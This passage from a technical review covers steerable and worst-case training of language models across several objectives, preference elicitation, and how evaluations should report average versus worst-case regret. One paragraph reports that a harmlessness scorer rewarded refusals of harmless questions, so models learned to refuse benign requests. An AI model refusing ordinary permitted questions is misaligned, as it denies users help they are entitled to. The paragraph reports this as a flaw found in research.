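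A small set can be enough because a model trained for one weighting also suits similar ones. Suppose that moving from weighting w to weighting v changes no model's value by more than e. If x is the best model for w and y is the best for v, then

value of x under v ≥ value of x under w − e ≥ value of y under w − e ≥ value of y under v − 2e

So a user with weighting v loses at most 2e by taking x.

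PALM starts with a *grid* of weightings. To build it, PALM gives one objective a relative weight of 1, takes the others from the list 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)², and so on up to 1, and rescales the weights to sum to one. With α = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, the list is 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1, which gives 13 weightings for two objectives. Evenly spaced points would be a poor choice near the edges. With a spacing of 0.1, someone with the weighting (0.95, 0.05) may be matched to (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the weight on the second objective.

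Next, PALM uses a *lazy search*, which trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. Suppose it has trained at both corners and found A and B, each worth 1 to the users it was trained for. The best attainable value is convex in the weighting, so the upper limit for a user at h = 0.5 is the average of those two values, which is also 1. A and B are worth only 0.60 there, so PALM trains a model for h = 0.5 and finds M, which lowers the upper limit there to 0.65. At every other weighting, one of the three models is now within 0.044 of the upper limit. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search stops after three training runs instead of 13.

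The last step is *pruning*, which removes unneeded models from the set. A is within 0.05 of the limit for every user with h of at least 0.5, and B is within 0.05 of it for every other user, so PALM drops M.

The final set comes with a guarantee. For every weighting, including those between grid points, some model has a value of at least (1 − ε) × the best attainable value − δ. If d is the number of objectives, then

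ε ≤ 2μ

δ ≤ 3dα × R + 2μ × F

number of models ≤ d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d−1)

R is the largest total score that any model can get, ignoring minus signs, and F is the largest drift penalty. The guarantee needs no prior, but it is loose. With two objectives scored from 0 to 1, no drift penalty, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows a loss of 20% plus 0.12 and up to 557 models. With four objectives, the limit rises to 86 million models. "Best attainable" means the best that the developer's training method can achieve, so any shortfall in the method adds to the loss.

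In experiments on a task with four objectives, PALM made a grid of 14,911 weightings but trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five. The reduction was small for a maths task with a grid of 13 weightings, where it trained between six and 13 models and kept three.

Kim and colleagues compared these sets with equally large sets trained on evenly spaced or random weightings. The table gives the average and the largest utility loss over the test weightings:

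| Task | Objectives | Models kept | PALM | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | 2 | 0.002 / 0.053 | 0.002 / 0.029 | 0.195 / 0.667 |
| Maths | 2 | 3 | 0.002 / 0.014 | 0.011 / 0.031 | 0.014 / 0.039 |
| Assistants | 3 | 6 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.022 / 0.246 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 5 | 0.010 / 0.065 | 0.031 / 0.128 | 0.028 / 0.122 |

(HelpSteer uses a different scale, so its losses aren't comparable with the others.)

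PALM usually has a lower average loss and a lower maximum loss than the evenly spaced set. On the safety task with two models, its average loss is slightly lower, 0.0019 against 0.0024, but its maximum loss is almost twice as large. The difference in averages is smaller than the sampling error, so the evenly spaced pair, which consists of the two corners, looks like the better choice.

The comparison also favours PALM in that it trains extra models and discards some, while the other methods keep every model they train. Kim and colleagues therefore ran PALM's search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid, with a similar number of training runs. The results were generally worse than with PALM's own grid, so the extra training doesn't fully explain PALM's advantage.

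The examples also show why spacing the weights evenly can produce a redundant model. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the models with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) gave almost the same answer, that it isn't wrong. A model that PALM selected, with weights (0.70, 0.30), answered that people generally consider it wrong.

### Reusing models for new weightings

A developer who has trained models for a few weightings of two objectives can try to serve other weightings without further training. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested two ways of doing this with Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), an extension of DPO that trains one model for each weighting. They trained six models with weights on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and put the remaining weight on harmlessness. For weights in between, such as 0.3, they either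 used the nearest trained model or averaged the parameters of the two neighbouring models. They compared each result with a model trained directly for that weight.

| Method | Average gap in helpfulness score | Average gap in harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

These gaps are noticeable, since the directly trained models' scores ranged over about 5 points for helpfulness and 9 for harm. Merging came closest to direct training overall, but neither method matched it consistently. The merged model's scores always fell between those of its two neighbours, while the directly trained model's sometimes fell outside that range.

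These gaps don't measure regret, because a model can differ from the directly trained one by being better. With a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, the merged model scored 6.81 for helpfulness and 12.42 for harm, while the directly trained model scored 4.75 and 11.97. A user with that weighting would prefer the merged model unless, before weighting, a point of harm mattered more than about 40 times as much as a point of helpfulness. Direct training is therefore an unreliable standard here, especially because Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once and can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

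They also ask whether users need a choice at all. When human raters scored answers for helpfulness and correctness, the two scores disagreed about which answer was better in only 3% of pairs, and MODPO improved both at every weight they tried, so users don't need a setting for that trade-off. In data scored by GPT-4, objectives that seemed compatible appeared to conflict after training, at least partly because the trained models produced long, repetitive answers. Both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 when the researchers limited repetition. An evaluator relying on the original scores might have attributed the whole conflict to people's values.

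### How answers reduce regret

A steerable system can serve a user well only if it has the right weighting, and one way to find it is to ask. If a user prefers x to y, then w · V(x) is at least as large as w · V(y), which rules out part of the simplex. With the three assistants, two answers can be enough:

| What the user has said | Possible values of h | Choice with smallest maximal regret | Its maximal regret |
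|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | M | 0.35 |
| Prefers A to B | 0.5 to 1 | A | 0.05 |
| Also prefers A to M | 0.5625 to 1 | A | 0 |

In 2004, Boutilier and colleagues used minimax regret to elicit preferences, and Regan and Boutilier later applied it to multi-step decisions. After each of the user's answers, the system finds the option with the lowest worst-case regret. It can stop asking once that regret is low enough, even if it doesn't know the user's exact weighting.

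People make mistakes, especially when two options are nearly equal, and a wrong answer can rule out their true weighting. The system can allow for this by ruling out fewer weightings after each answer. If users may answer wrongly whenever two utilities are within 0.1 of each other, a preference for A over B shows only that h is at least 0.4375. A is still the best choice, but its maximal regret is now 0.10 instead of 0.05.

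Stopping early works when the options are already known, but a developer who will use the answers to build something new needs the weighting itself. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* elicits this weighting for the rules that decide who gets a donor heart. It asks people to compare the overall results of two allocation systems rather than two patients. One system might save more people on the waiting list but give fewer hearts to patients from disadvantaged communities. A computer then searches for rules that produce the results people want.

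The method asks questions in two phases. In the first, which has up to 30 questions, it keeps track of every weighting that fits the answers so far and chooses questions that cut through the middle of that set. In the second, it works through a list of millions of candidate weightings, asking the person to rank a small sample and using the ranking to eliminate many others without further questions. If the answers contain no errors, the estimated weighting gives the utility of any result to within ε, when weights and results are each scaled so that their squares sum to one. By the same reasoning as for PALM, if the system chooses the best policy under the estimate, the person loses at most 2ε in utility, which is 0.10 for the study's ε of 0.05.

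The method assumes that utilities are weighted sums. The same work proves that if people could have any preferences, as long as they never minded an improvement, the information needed to find the best option could grow exponentially with the number of objectives, even for two people.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the questions, needing about 40 each on average (range 17 to 74). They then answered ten more as a check, and their estimated weightings predicted 76% of those answers. This rose to 91% when the researchers allowed a margin of 0.1 in utility, so most errors concerned options that were nearly equal. For the 13 people who had also explained their answers in words, the weighted sums were right 82% of the time, while language models that read the explanations were right at most 79% of the time. This supports the use of weighted sums, although the group was small.

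Everyone has to live under the same allocation rules, so the researchers averaged the 26 weightings and looked for a policy that suited the average:

| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
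| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Short travel distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In a simulation with historical records, the new policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US rules, with utility measured using the average weighting. The weights participants gave hard-to-match patients varied widely relative to their low mean, so at least a few participants must have given these patients far more weight than the policy does. Someone who cared only about travel distance would prefer the current rules, under which hearts travel 610 miles on average instead of 731. The 95% figure doesn't measure these people's regret.

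### When people can't choose

Pairwise comparison methods usually require people to pick one of two options. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that this requirement can hide a conflict within a single person. Someone may believe both that a runaway trolley should spare as many people as possible and that it should spare their family. If the choice is between their mother and 1,000 strangers, they may have no settled answer. If they are forced to choose, they might answer at random or always follow the same priority, and the system would treat the answer as a real preference.

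In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that such answers caused large errors on some measures of learning and modest errors on others. Letting people say that they couldn't decide avoided these distortions and could considerably reduce the number of questions. The example of the three assistants shows why "I can't decide" can be an informative answer. Suppose a user says that A and B are too close to call, meaning that their utilities are within 0.1 of each other. Then h is between 0.4375 and 0.5625, exactly the range where M is best, so this one answer reduces maximal regret to zero.

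But this works only if the user is indifferent. Someone torn between two strong priorities may also say "too close to call" even though their weights aren't balanced. Flanigan and Si therefore treat conflict and indifference as separate states, though they found that even a general "can't decide" option made learning faster.

They also point out that some values concern a whole set of decisions. For example, a person may want harm not to fall disproportionately on one group, and no single case can show whether a rule meets that aim. The heart transplant questions partly avoid this problem because they compare overall results, including how many disadvantaged patients get a heart. A developer can't learn about such values by asking people to compare two answers from a language model.

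### Who can still lose out

Steering doesn't help when everyone has to share the outcome. For example, a hospital needs one set of rules for allocating hearts, even if each patient has their own assistant. In the 90/10 population, where 90% of people have h = 0.9 and the rest have h = 0.1, knowing everyone's exact weighting wouldn't change the regrets from a single shared system.

An assistant's setting can also affect people other than the user. Suppose a doctor with h = 0.9 sets an assistant to A, and a patient with h = 0.1 has to rely on its advice. The doctor has no regret, but the patient loses 0.64 compared with B. Expected utility and maximal utility loss leave out the patient's loss if the evaluator counts only users. Tsoi and Dönmez's safety models show how much a setting can matter to others. On a test set that included malicious requests, the average harm score rose from −2.4 with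 all the weight on harmlessness to 13.2 with all of it on helpfulness. A developer may therefore need to limit the available settings to protect other people, even though this gives some users regret.

Many users also can't state their weighting. Kim and colleagues note that someone who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may set the weights to (0.75, 0.25) and find that the model doesn't behave as they intended. Showing people a few models with sample answers may work better than asking for numbers. People's priorities also change, so a weighting that was once accurate can later produce regret. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who cares more about reliability on the day of an important meeting.

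Other users never change the settings, so for them the default is a fixed system. Suppose 60% of each group in the 90/10 population keep the default and the rest choose the assistant that suits them best. If the default is A, the average regret is 0.04 and the largest is 0.64. If the default is M, the average is 0.16 and the largest is 0.27. Steering lowers the average in both cases but leaves the largest regret unchanged, so the developer still has to choose between the two criteria when setting the default.

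## What happens to each group when a model is trained for the worst case?

Ordinary training on people's comparisons raises an average, so the model usually follows the majority. Worst-case training concentrates on whichever group or value weighting currently has the worst result. "Worst" can mean the highest training loss, the lowest return (the utility the model delivers, as scored by reward models) or the largest regret. A group can come last on one measure but not on another, so the choice of measure affects who gains.

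### Three methods from 2024

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses return. It learns several reward models for people with different preferences, then trains one language model to make the lowest reward as high as possible. If R_g(π) is the average reward that group g gets from policy π, the objective is

max over π of [min over g of R_g(π)]

Maximin trains a model to maximize the reward of the group that gets the least. *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) raises two objections to it. The first is that comparisons don't fix the zero point of a group's rewards, and moving that point can change which group comes last. Setting the reward for each group's worst answer to zero solves this. The second objection, which remains after that fix, is that maximin can make a large sacrifice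 for a tiny gain, as in the earlier choice between P and Q. In the paper's example, maximin raises one user's reward by 0.01 and lowers another's by 9, while minimax regret avoids this trade.

Group robust preference optimisation, by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), uses training loss. The model receives a label for the user's group, and training minimises the largest group loss:

min over π of [max over g of L_g(π)]

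L_g is the DPO loss on group g's comparisons. It falls as the model learns to favour the answers the group preferred. Training gives more weight to groups with higher losses. Brodkey and colleagues point out that this weighting controls only the highest loss, so a group with a lower loss may still be far from its best possible result.

Chidambaram and colleagues use regret, and they don't need to know who belongs to which group. Their method starts with one model for each of K types of annotator. It estimates from each annotator's choices how likely they are to belong to each type, retrains each model on everyone's comparisons weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. It then looks for the mixture of the K models that makes the largest regret as small as possible:

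min over mixtures π of [max over g of (R_g(π_g) − R_g(π))]

Here π_g is the model trained for type g. The method doesn't need to learn the rewards separately, because DPO raises an answer's probability according to how much the type values it. The type's reward for an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability rises, plus an amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels out of regret. As with other methods that learn from comparisons, a type whose members choose more consistently is treated as having more at stake.

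The test used 200 simulated annotators, three types and three answers. Each type valued only its own favourite answer, at 15 points on average. Standard DPO always chose the largest type's favourite, while the new method gave the three answers roughly equal shares. The experiment's reward rule then implies approximately these regrets:

| Type | Share of annotators | Regret, standard DPO | Regret, minimax mixture |
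|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 53.5% | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 33.5% | 15 | 10 |
| Smallest | 13% | 15 | 10 |
| Average | | 7.0 | 10 |

Members of the two smaller types gained 5 points each, and members of the largest type lost 10. Average regret rose by more than 40%, so an evaluator who minimises expected loss would have kept standard DPO.

The sacrifice is this large partly because no answer in the experiment was a compromise. The method could also miss an existing compromise, because it only mixes models trained for single types. With the earlier assistants A = (1.0, 0.2), B = (0.2, 1.0) and M = (0.65, 0.65), the best mixture of A and B has a maximal regret of 0.40, while M's is 0.35. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe how to train a new policy directly, which could find something like M, but they left tests on language models to later work.

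### How MAESTRO chooses what to train on

A steerable language model can take the user's weighting from its prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Its developer has to choose which weightings to train it on. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that no fixed choice they tried worked in every case. Training mostly on balanced weightings was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it left the model with a narrow range of trade-offs, and training on weightings that favoured one goal more heavily restored that range.

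Their method, MAESTRO, uses an adversary to choose the weightings. The objective is

max over models θ of [min over α of the average of w · J(θ, w)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

J(θ, w) lists the model's average scores when a user asks for the weighting w. A Dirichlet distribution has one positive number α for each objective. When every α equals 1, all weightings are equally likely. Large equal values concentrate the draws near the even split, values below 1 push them towards the corners, where one objective has all the weight, and raising one value favours that objective.

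Training starts with every α in the Dirichlet distribution set to 1, then repeats two steps. First, the adversary draws eight weightings, collects the model's answer to a prompt under each, and multiplies each α by a factor that makes weightings like the low-scoring ones more likely. Then the model trains on 64 prompts with weightings drawn from the updated distribution. The Dirichlet distribution spreads training over a range of similar weightings. If the adversary could choose only the single worst weighting, the model would train on that one alone, and the choice could change sharply from one round to the next.

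Lee and colleagues use a lemma to show what an average objective can miss. Divide the weightings into a large region and a small one that has a share ε of the probability. One model has utility u in the large region and v in the small one, where v is no higher than u. A rival model gains Δ in the large region and loses Δ in the small one, so its average utility is higher by

(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ

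The rival therefore scores higher than the original on an average objective whenever ε is below one half, however large Δ is. It scores lower on a worst-case objective because its lowest utility is v − Δ instead of v.

The limit is one half only because the gain and the loss are equal. If each majority member gains g and each minority member loses l, the limit is g/(g + l). For a switch from M to A in the 90/10 population, this gives the break-even share of 42% found earlier. If each majority member gained only 0.01, optimizing the average would still sacrifice any minority smaller than about 2.6%.

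MAESTRO trains where return is low rather than where regret is high. Suppose a model could already switch perfectly between A, B and M. It would return 1.0 to a user at either corner and 0.65 to a user with h = 0.5, which is the most that any of the three can give that user. No user would have any regret, but an adversary that selects for low return would keep training the model on the middle. If the model then got worse at helpfulness and returned only 0.8 to the helpfulness-only user, that user would have the largest regret, at 0.2. The adversary would still train on the middle, because the lowest return would still be 0.65.

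Lee and colleagues report that returns were far higher at the corners, where all the weight is on one objective, than near the centre, and that the adversary concentrated on weightings in between. They conclude that the adversary had found genuine conflicts between objectives. They may be right, but the best attainable utility is convex in the weighting, so it tends to dip in the middle even for a perfect model. A low return there doesn't show that the model needs more training.

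A model with low regret at every weighting also meets MAESTRO's objective. Lee and colleagues prove that if a model's utility is within ε of the best attainable at every weighting, its worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. The converse is false, because a model with the best possible worst-case return can still leave some users far short of what they could have had.

The adversary scores each answer relative to the others in the batch, instead of using raw returns, to stop an objective with large numbers from dominating. This roughly subtracts the batch average on each objective, whereas regret would subtract the best attainable utility. Lee and colleagues describe this part of the method as a heuristic, so the stated objective only approximates what the adversary does.

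### Who gained and lost under MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. They used two sets of conversations, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and a set of Reddit posts to summarise. Of the rival methods below, Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups merge several trained models, while Rewards-in-Context and Panacea train a steerable model without an adversary. The table gives the lowest, average and highest return over 11 weightings, averaged over five runs. (The highest return is the lowest plus the gap that Lee and colleagues report between them.)

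| Method | BeaverTails: harmless and helpful | BeaverTails: humorous and helpful | Summaries: brief and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 / 0.98 / 2.33 | 0.35 / 1.00 / 2.35 | −0.27 / 0.33 / 1.68 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 / 1.12 / 2.41 | 0.67 / 1.23 / 2.49 | −0.18 / 0.65 / 2.07 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 / 0.83 / 2.19 | −0.05 / 0.90 / 2.26 | −0.24 / 0.33 / 1.08 |
| Panacea | 0.32 / 0.77 / 1.56 | 0.20 / 0.77 / 1.54 | −0.62 / 0.67 / 2.52 |
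| MAESTRO | 0.76 / 1.32 / 1.92 | 1.08 / 1.51 / 2.19 | −0.28 / 0.60 / 1.87 |

On the harmless and helpful task, MAESTRO's return was 0.35 higher than Bone Soups' for the worst-served weighting and 0.20 higher on average, but 0.49 lower for the best-served weighting. With humour, the lowest return also rose, by 0.42, and the highest fell by 0.29. Returns were highest when most of the weight was on one objective, so the people who lost were probably those with one strong priority.

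That loss may come from making one model serve everybody rather than from the adversary, because Panacea, which also relies on one conditioned model, gave its best-served weighting an even lower return. The fairest test of the adversary replaces it with a fixed distribution and leaves the rest of MAESTRO unchanged. Lee and colleagues ran this test on HH-RLHF with three fixed distributions, and MAESTRO matched or beat all of them. For this dataset, they plot the trade-offs instead of reporting lowest returns. MAESTRO's advantage was modest for harmlessness paired with helpfulness and much larger for humour paired with helpfulness. The fixed distribution that concentrated on balanced weightings was the best of the three on one pair and the worst on the other, so a developer couldn't have picked a good one without trying several.

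Worst-case training did little for summaries. MAESTRO's lowest return ranked fourth of five, and Bone Soups had a better lowest, average and highest return. Lee and colleagues explain that the objectives hardly conflicted. The two reward models ranked a pair of summaries the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness models gave the same ranking only 26% of the time. The adversary has little to correct when the worst-served weighting is barely worse off than the others.

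Training MAESTRO on the harmless and helpful task took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model at each of the 11 weightings.

### Separate benchmarks for overlapping groups

MAESTRO protects value weightings, regardless of who holds them. A developer who wants to protect groups of people has a further problem, because people belong to several groups at once. A 50-year-old woman who knows little about coffee belongs to at least three groups, which may need different recommendations, but she can get only one. A separate policy for every combination of groups would avoid this conflict, but 20 groups have over a million combinations.

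Brodkey and colleagues' method, *groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF), uses one "specialist" for each group. A specialist is a list of the probabilities of giving each candidate answer. A user gets a weighted mixture of the specialists for her groups. When she compares two answers, each of those specialists shifts towards the one she chose. A group's weight rises if its specialist would have done better than the mixture. The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds of training.

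The guarantee covers every named group at once:

group's average utility ≥ (best average utility from one fixed policy for that group) / F − error

F is the factor that Gölz and colleagues found for Nash learning. It equals 2.34 when users pick their best answer over their worst 99% of the time. Nash learning gives this guarantee only for the population as a whole. With GLHF, each group has its own benchmark, so the guarantee limits a relative form of regret. F is a worst-case figure. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the loss approaches zero, apart from the error term, if a group's members share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give.

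They tested GLHF on 3,369 people who had each rated four coffees from 1 to 5. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who mainly work from home. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, and the researchers measured utility from the ratings of people they had held back. The results are distortions, here the best average utility that one fixed policy could give a group divided by what the group got. For the group with the highest distortion in each run, the means were:

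| Method | Mean worst-group distortion | Share of the benchmark this represents |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 93% |
| Untrained, all coffees equally likely | 1.12 | 89% |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 80% |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 78% |

The worst-served group did better with a coffee picked at random than with either method that trained one policy for everyone. Those methods raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several subgroups. Letting Nash learning move further from random choice improved the overall result but made results worse for older people, women and people with less expertise.

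GLHF had a lower distortion than Nash learning in all six groups, including the group of everyone (0.992 against 1.005). A figure below 1 is possible because GLHF can give different coffees to different people, while the benchmark gives everyone the same mixture. So the minority gained here without making the majority worse off, unlike with the simulated annotators. But Nash learning had no access to group memberships, so the result shows the value of that information. Brodkey and colleagues say the result doesn't show that GLHF is better than other methods that use group memberships.

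A repeat of the study used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" GLHF's figure was 1.07 and Nash learning's was 1.36, but the ratings came from a language model playing sixteen characters, so these results aren't evidence about human groups.

### When protecting a minority costs the majority

A system that only advises people can also leave some of them worse off. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study systems that shorten a list of options before the user, who may make mistakes, picks one. They compare maximising total welfare with requiring *uplift*, meaning that every type of user does better with the system than alone. Uplift measures gains over the status quo, so it differs from worst-case return and regret.

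Suppose a map service shortlists two of three routes, X, Y and Z. Of its users, 99% want X but pick Z by mistake 10% of the time if both are on the list. The other 1% want Z but pick Y by mistake 10% of the time. The right route is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing.

| What the service shows | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| X and Y | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 |
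| X and Z | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| X and Z 95% of the time, otherwise X and Y | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.905 |

Showing X and Y maximises total welfare but removes the only route the minority wants. No fixed shortlist makes both types better off than they would be alone, but the random rule in the last row does. Song and colleagues prove that total welfare is always highest without randomness, but that uplift sometimes requires randomness.

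The random rule lowers total welfare. Compared with always showing X and Y, it gives each minority user 0.95 more and each majority user 0.095 less. In a group of 100 people, the minority gains 0.95 in total and the majority loses about 9.4. Song and colleagues found in numerical experiments that requiring uplift usually lowered total welfare, especially when one type dominated the population. They also show that uplift is sometimes impossible.

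Developers can limit the majority's loss by choosing how much protection to give. Brodkey and colleagues describe a method by Latham and Moharrami (2026) that maximises the population's average welfare, less a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, while keeping each protected group above a set minimum. The majority then gives up only what the minimum requires, but someone has to choose and defend that minimum.

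### Small groups and noisy answers

The groups that most need protection are often the hardest to learn about. GLHF's guarantee rests on an upper limit on the margin by which any fixed rival could beat the policy in a group's comparisons, measured as the share of wins minus the share of losses. The main part of that limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of group members in the data, so it is about ten times as large for a group with 1% of users as for the whole population. For the 483 people aged 45 or over in the coffee study, the formula gives a limit of about 2.5 at 95% confidence, which rules nothing out because the margin can never exceed 1. Reducing the limit to 0.1 would take more than a million users, so the evidence that GLHF helped this group comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

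Noisy answers can also make a group look neglected, so a method that minimises the highest loss may keep prioritising a group that has little left to gain. With DPO, for example, if 30% of a group's recorded choices are random mistakes, even a perfect model's average loss for that group can't fall below 0.61, which is close to the untrained loss of 0.69.

Regret avoids this error only if the developer knows the best attainable result for each group. Chidambaram and colleagues estimate that result from the model trained for the group. If that model learned from 20 inconsistent annotators, it may perform poorly, and the shared model will then seem to serve the group well only because it is being compared with a poor model.

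In the coffee study, noise in the simulated users' choices sometimes cancelled the benefit of training. When users chose a coffee they had rated 5 over one they had rated 1 only 62% of the time, a version of GLHF that compared random pairs had a worst-group distortion of 1.125, compared with 1.122 for the untrained policy.

A reward model can also make systematic errors. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness scorer rewarded refusals even for harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Models with a heavy weight on harmlessness learned to refuse such questions, and a different scorer gave them lower scores for refusing. Every method had this problem, including MAESTRO. But when an adversary relies on a faulty scorer, high scores can hide the model's failures from it.

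### How the choice of groups changes the result

In the 90/10 population, an evaluator who compares the two kinds of user finds that the largest group regret is 0.64 for A and 0.27 for M, so she picks M. Suppose she instead groups users by region, and each region has the same 90/10 mix. The average regret in every region is then 0.064 for A and 0.27 for M, so she picks A if she minimises the largest group regret. The caution-minded users still have a regret of 0.64 under A, but she can't see this from the regional averages.

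Brodkey and colleagues chose their coffee groups partly because the groups' preferences differed from the population's. In the sample used to choose them, the preferences of older people, women and people with less expertise went against the overall pattern. The researchers had also explored the data before choosing. The gap between 1.08 and 1.28 therefore shows what can happen to groups that disagree with the majority, and randomly chosen groups might show a smaller gap.

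A developer who infers groups from people's choices doesn't have to name them, but must still decide how many to look for. If that number is too low, the method may merge a small minority into a larger group. Chidambaram and colleagues also assume that every group of annotators gets the same mix of prompts, which would be false if, for instance, nurses and parents asked a medical assistant about different things.

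GLHF's error grows slowly with the number of groups. If the coffee study had used 600 groups instead of 6, the main part of the error for a group of a given size would have risen by about 40%. But a finer division also makes the groups smaller, and a group one-tenth the size has more than three times the error.

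## What should an evaluation of an AI system report?

An evaluator should publish the objectives, groups, prior and rival systems she chose along with a system's score, because the score depends on these choices and readers can't interpret it without them. The rest of the report should depend on how people will use the results. Some readers want to rank systems, some must decide whether to release one, and buyers and affected groups want to know which system suits them.

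### Ranking, releasing and choosing

Someone who ranks systems needs a measure that stays comparable when new systems appear. Average utility under a fixed prior does, but with maximal regret, a new release can reverse the order of two older systems unless the evaluator fixes the best attainable scores in advance.

An evaluator who advises on release should report how much each group would gain or lose compared with the status quo, because a release decision compares a system with the situation without it. The assistants are again A = (1.0, 0.2), B = (0.2, 1.0) and M = (0.65, 0.65), with helpfulness listed first. Suppose patients now ring an advice line that scores (0.3, 0.9), and the hospital will close it once it installs an assistant. Caution-minded patients, who put a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, get 0.84 from the line, 0.28 from A and 0.65 from M. M has the smallest maximal regret of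 the three assistants, but it would leave these patients 0.19 worse off than they are now. Adding the line to the comparison wouldn't reveal this loss, because the line is no patient's best option and so leaves the assistants' regret unchanged.

A buyer that knows its users mainly needs the scores on each objective. If a clinic's patients put an average weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the clinic can work out that they would get an average of 0.76 from A, 0.44 from B and 0.65 from M, without using anyone else's prior. A patients' group needs the results its members would get from the system and from the alternatives.

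### The average or the maximum as a headline

An average is a good headline figure when people will use a system many times and the evaluator knows how often each set of values comes up. This is especially true when gains and losses fall on the same person. If a nurse's questions call for a helpfulness weight of 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 the rest of the time, her average utility from A over a year will be close to 0.856. Averages are also easier to measure precisely. If testers score 20 equally large groups with a standard error of 0.05 each, the average has a standard error of 0.011.

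But 0.856 is also A's average when one patient in ten gets 0.28 every time. A rare disaster may also barely change the average. If one answer in 10,000 recommends a fatal dose and counts as a loss of 1, the average loss rises by 0.0001, which would be lost in rounding.

The evaluator can reduce this second problem by giving serious errors a higher cost. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, test language models on questions with different costs for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and refusing a question that the model could have answered loses 2. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

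p − (1 − p)L ≥ −2, or p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L)

The model's confidence should therefore be at least 25% if an error has a loss of 3, and at least 73% if the loss is 10. Someone still has to set these losses. Lei and colleagues asked language models which failures would have the worst consequences, and had people check a selection of the answers.

Worst-case regret is a better headline figure than expected loss when a loss is grave or irreversible, because the person who suffers it can't make it up through later use. It also suits cases where nobody can defend a prior over people's values. But it doesn't show how many people are affected, and the stakeholder with the greatest regret may be hypothetical.

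Maximal regret also doesn't solve the problem of the fatal dose. It is calculated from scores averaged over many conversations, so one fatal answer in 10,000 barely changes it. The evaluation should therefore report rare harms separately.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system that reports three kinds of loss separately:

- **Expected loss** is the average.
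- **Stressed loss** is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that many systems share. It doesn't require a probability.
- **Tail loss** covers the worst outcomes, for example the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Evaluators should report it only if they have a defensible distribution of losses.

An evaluation needs at least one stress scenario for every serious or irreversible harm. If a harm has none, the evaluator must record that she doesn't know whether the hospital could withstand it, however low the expected loss is. Srivastava keeps the figures separate instead of combining them into one score. He also records the test results, the assessment of the evidence and the decision separately, so passing a test doesn't automatically authorise release.

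He also gives a formula for rare failures. If n independent trials produce no failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It takes 299 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Showing that fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a fatal dose would take about 30,000 such trials.

Neither stressed loss nor maximal regret needs probabilities. Stressed loss measures how bad an event could be, while maximal regret measures how poorly the system could suit someone's values. A hospital might need both measures. Srivastava acknowledges that the procedure has not been empirically validated, so whether it improves decisions is unknown.

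### A report on A, B and M

The table below gives enough information for most of these uses. It is based on the earlier estimates of the share of helpfulness-minded patients, 90% from the hospital manager and 30% from the patients' advocate. The comparison set is A, B and M.

| | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Caution score | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Helpfulness-minded patients: utility (regret) | 0.92 (0) | 0.28 (0.64) | 0.65 (0.27) |
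| Caution-minded patients: utility (regret) | 0.28 (0.64) | 0.92 (0) | 0.65 (0.27) |
| Expected regret, manager's prior | 0.064 | 0.576 | 0.27 |
| Expected regret, advocate's prior | 0.448 | 0.192 | 0.27 |
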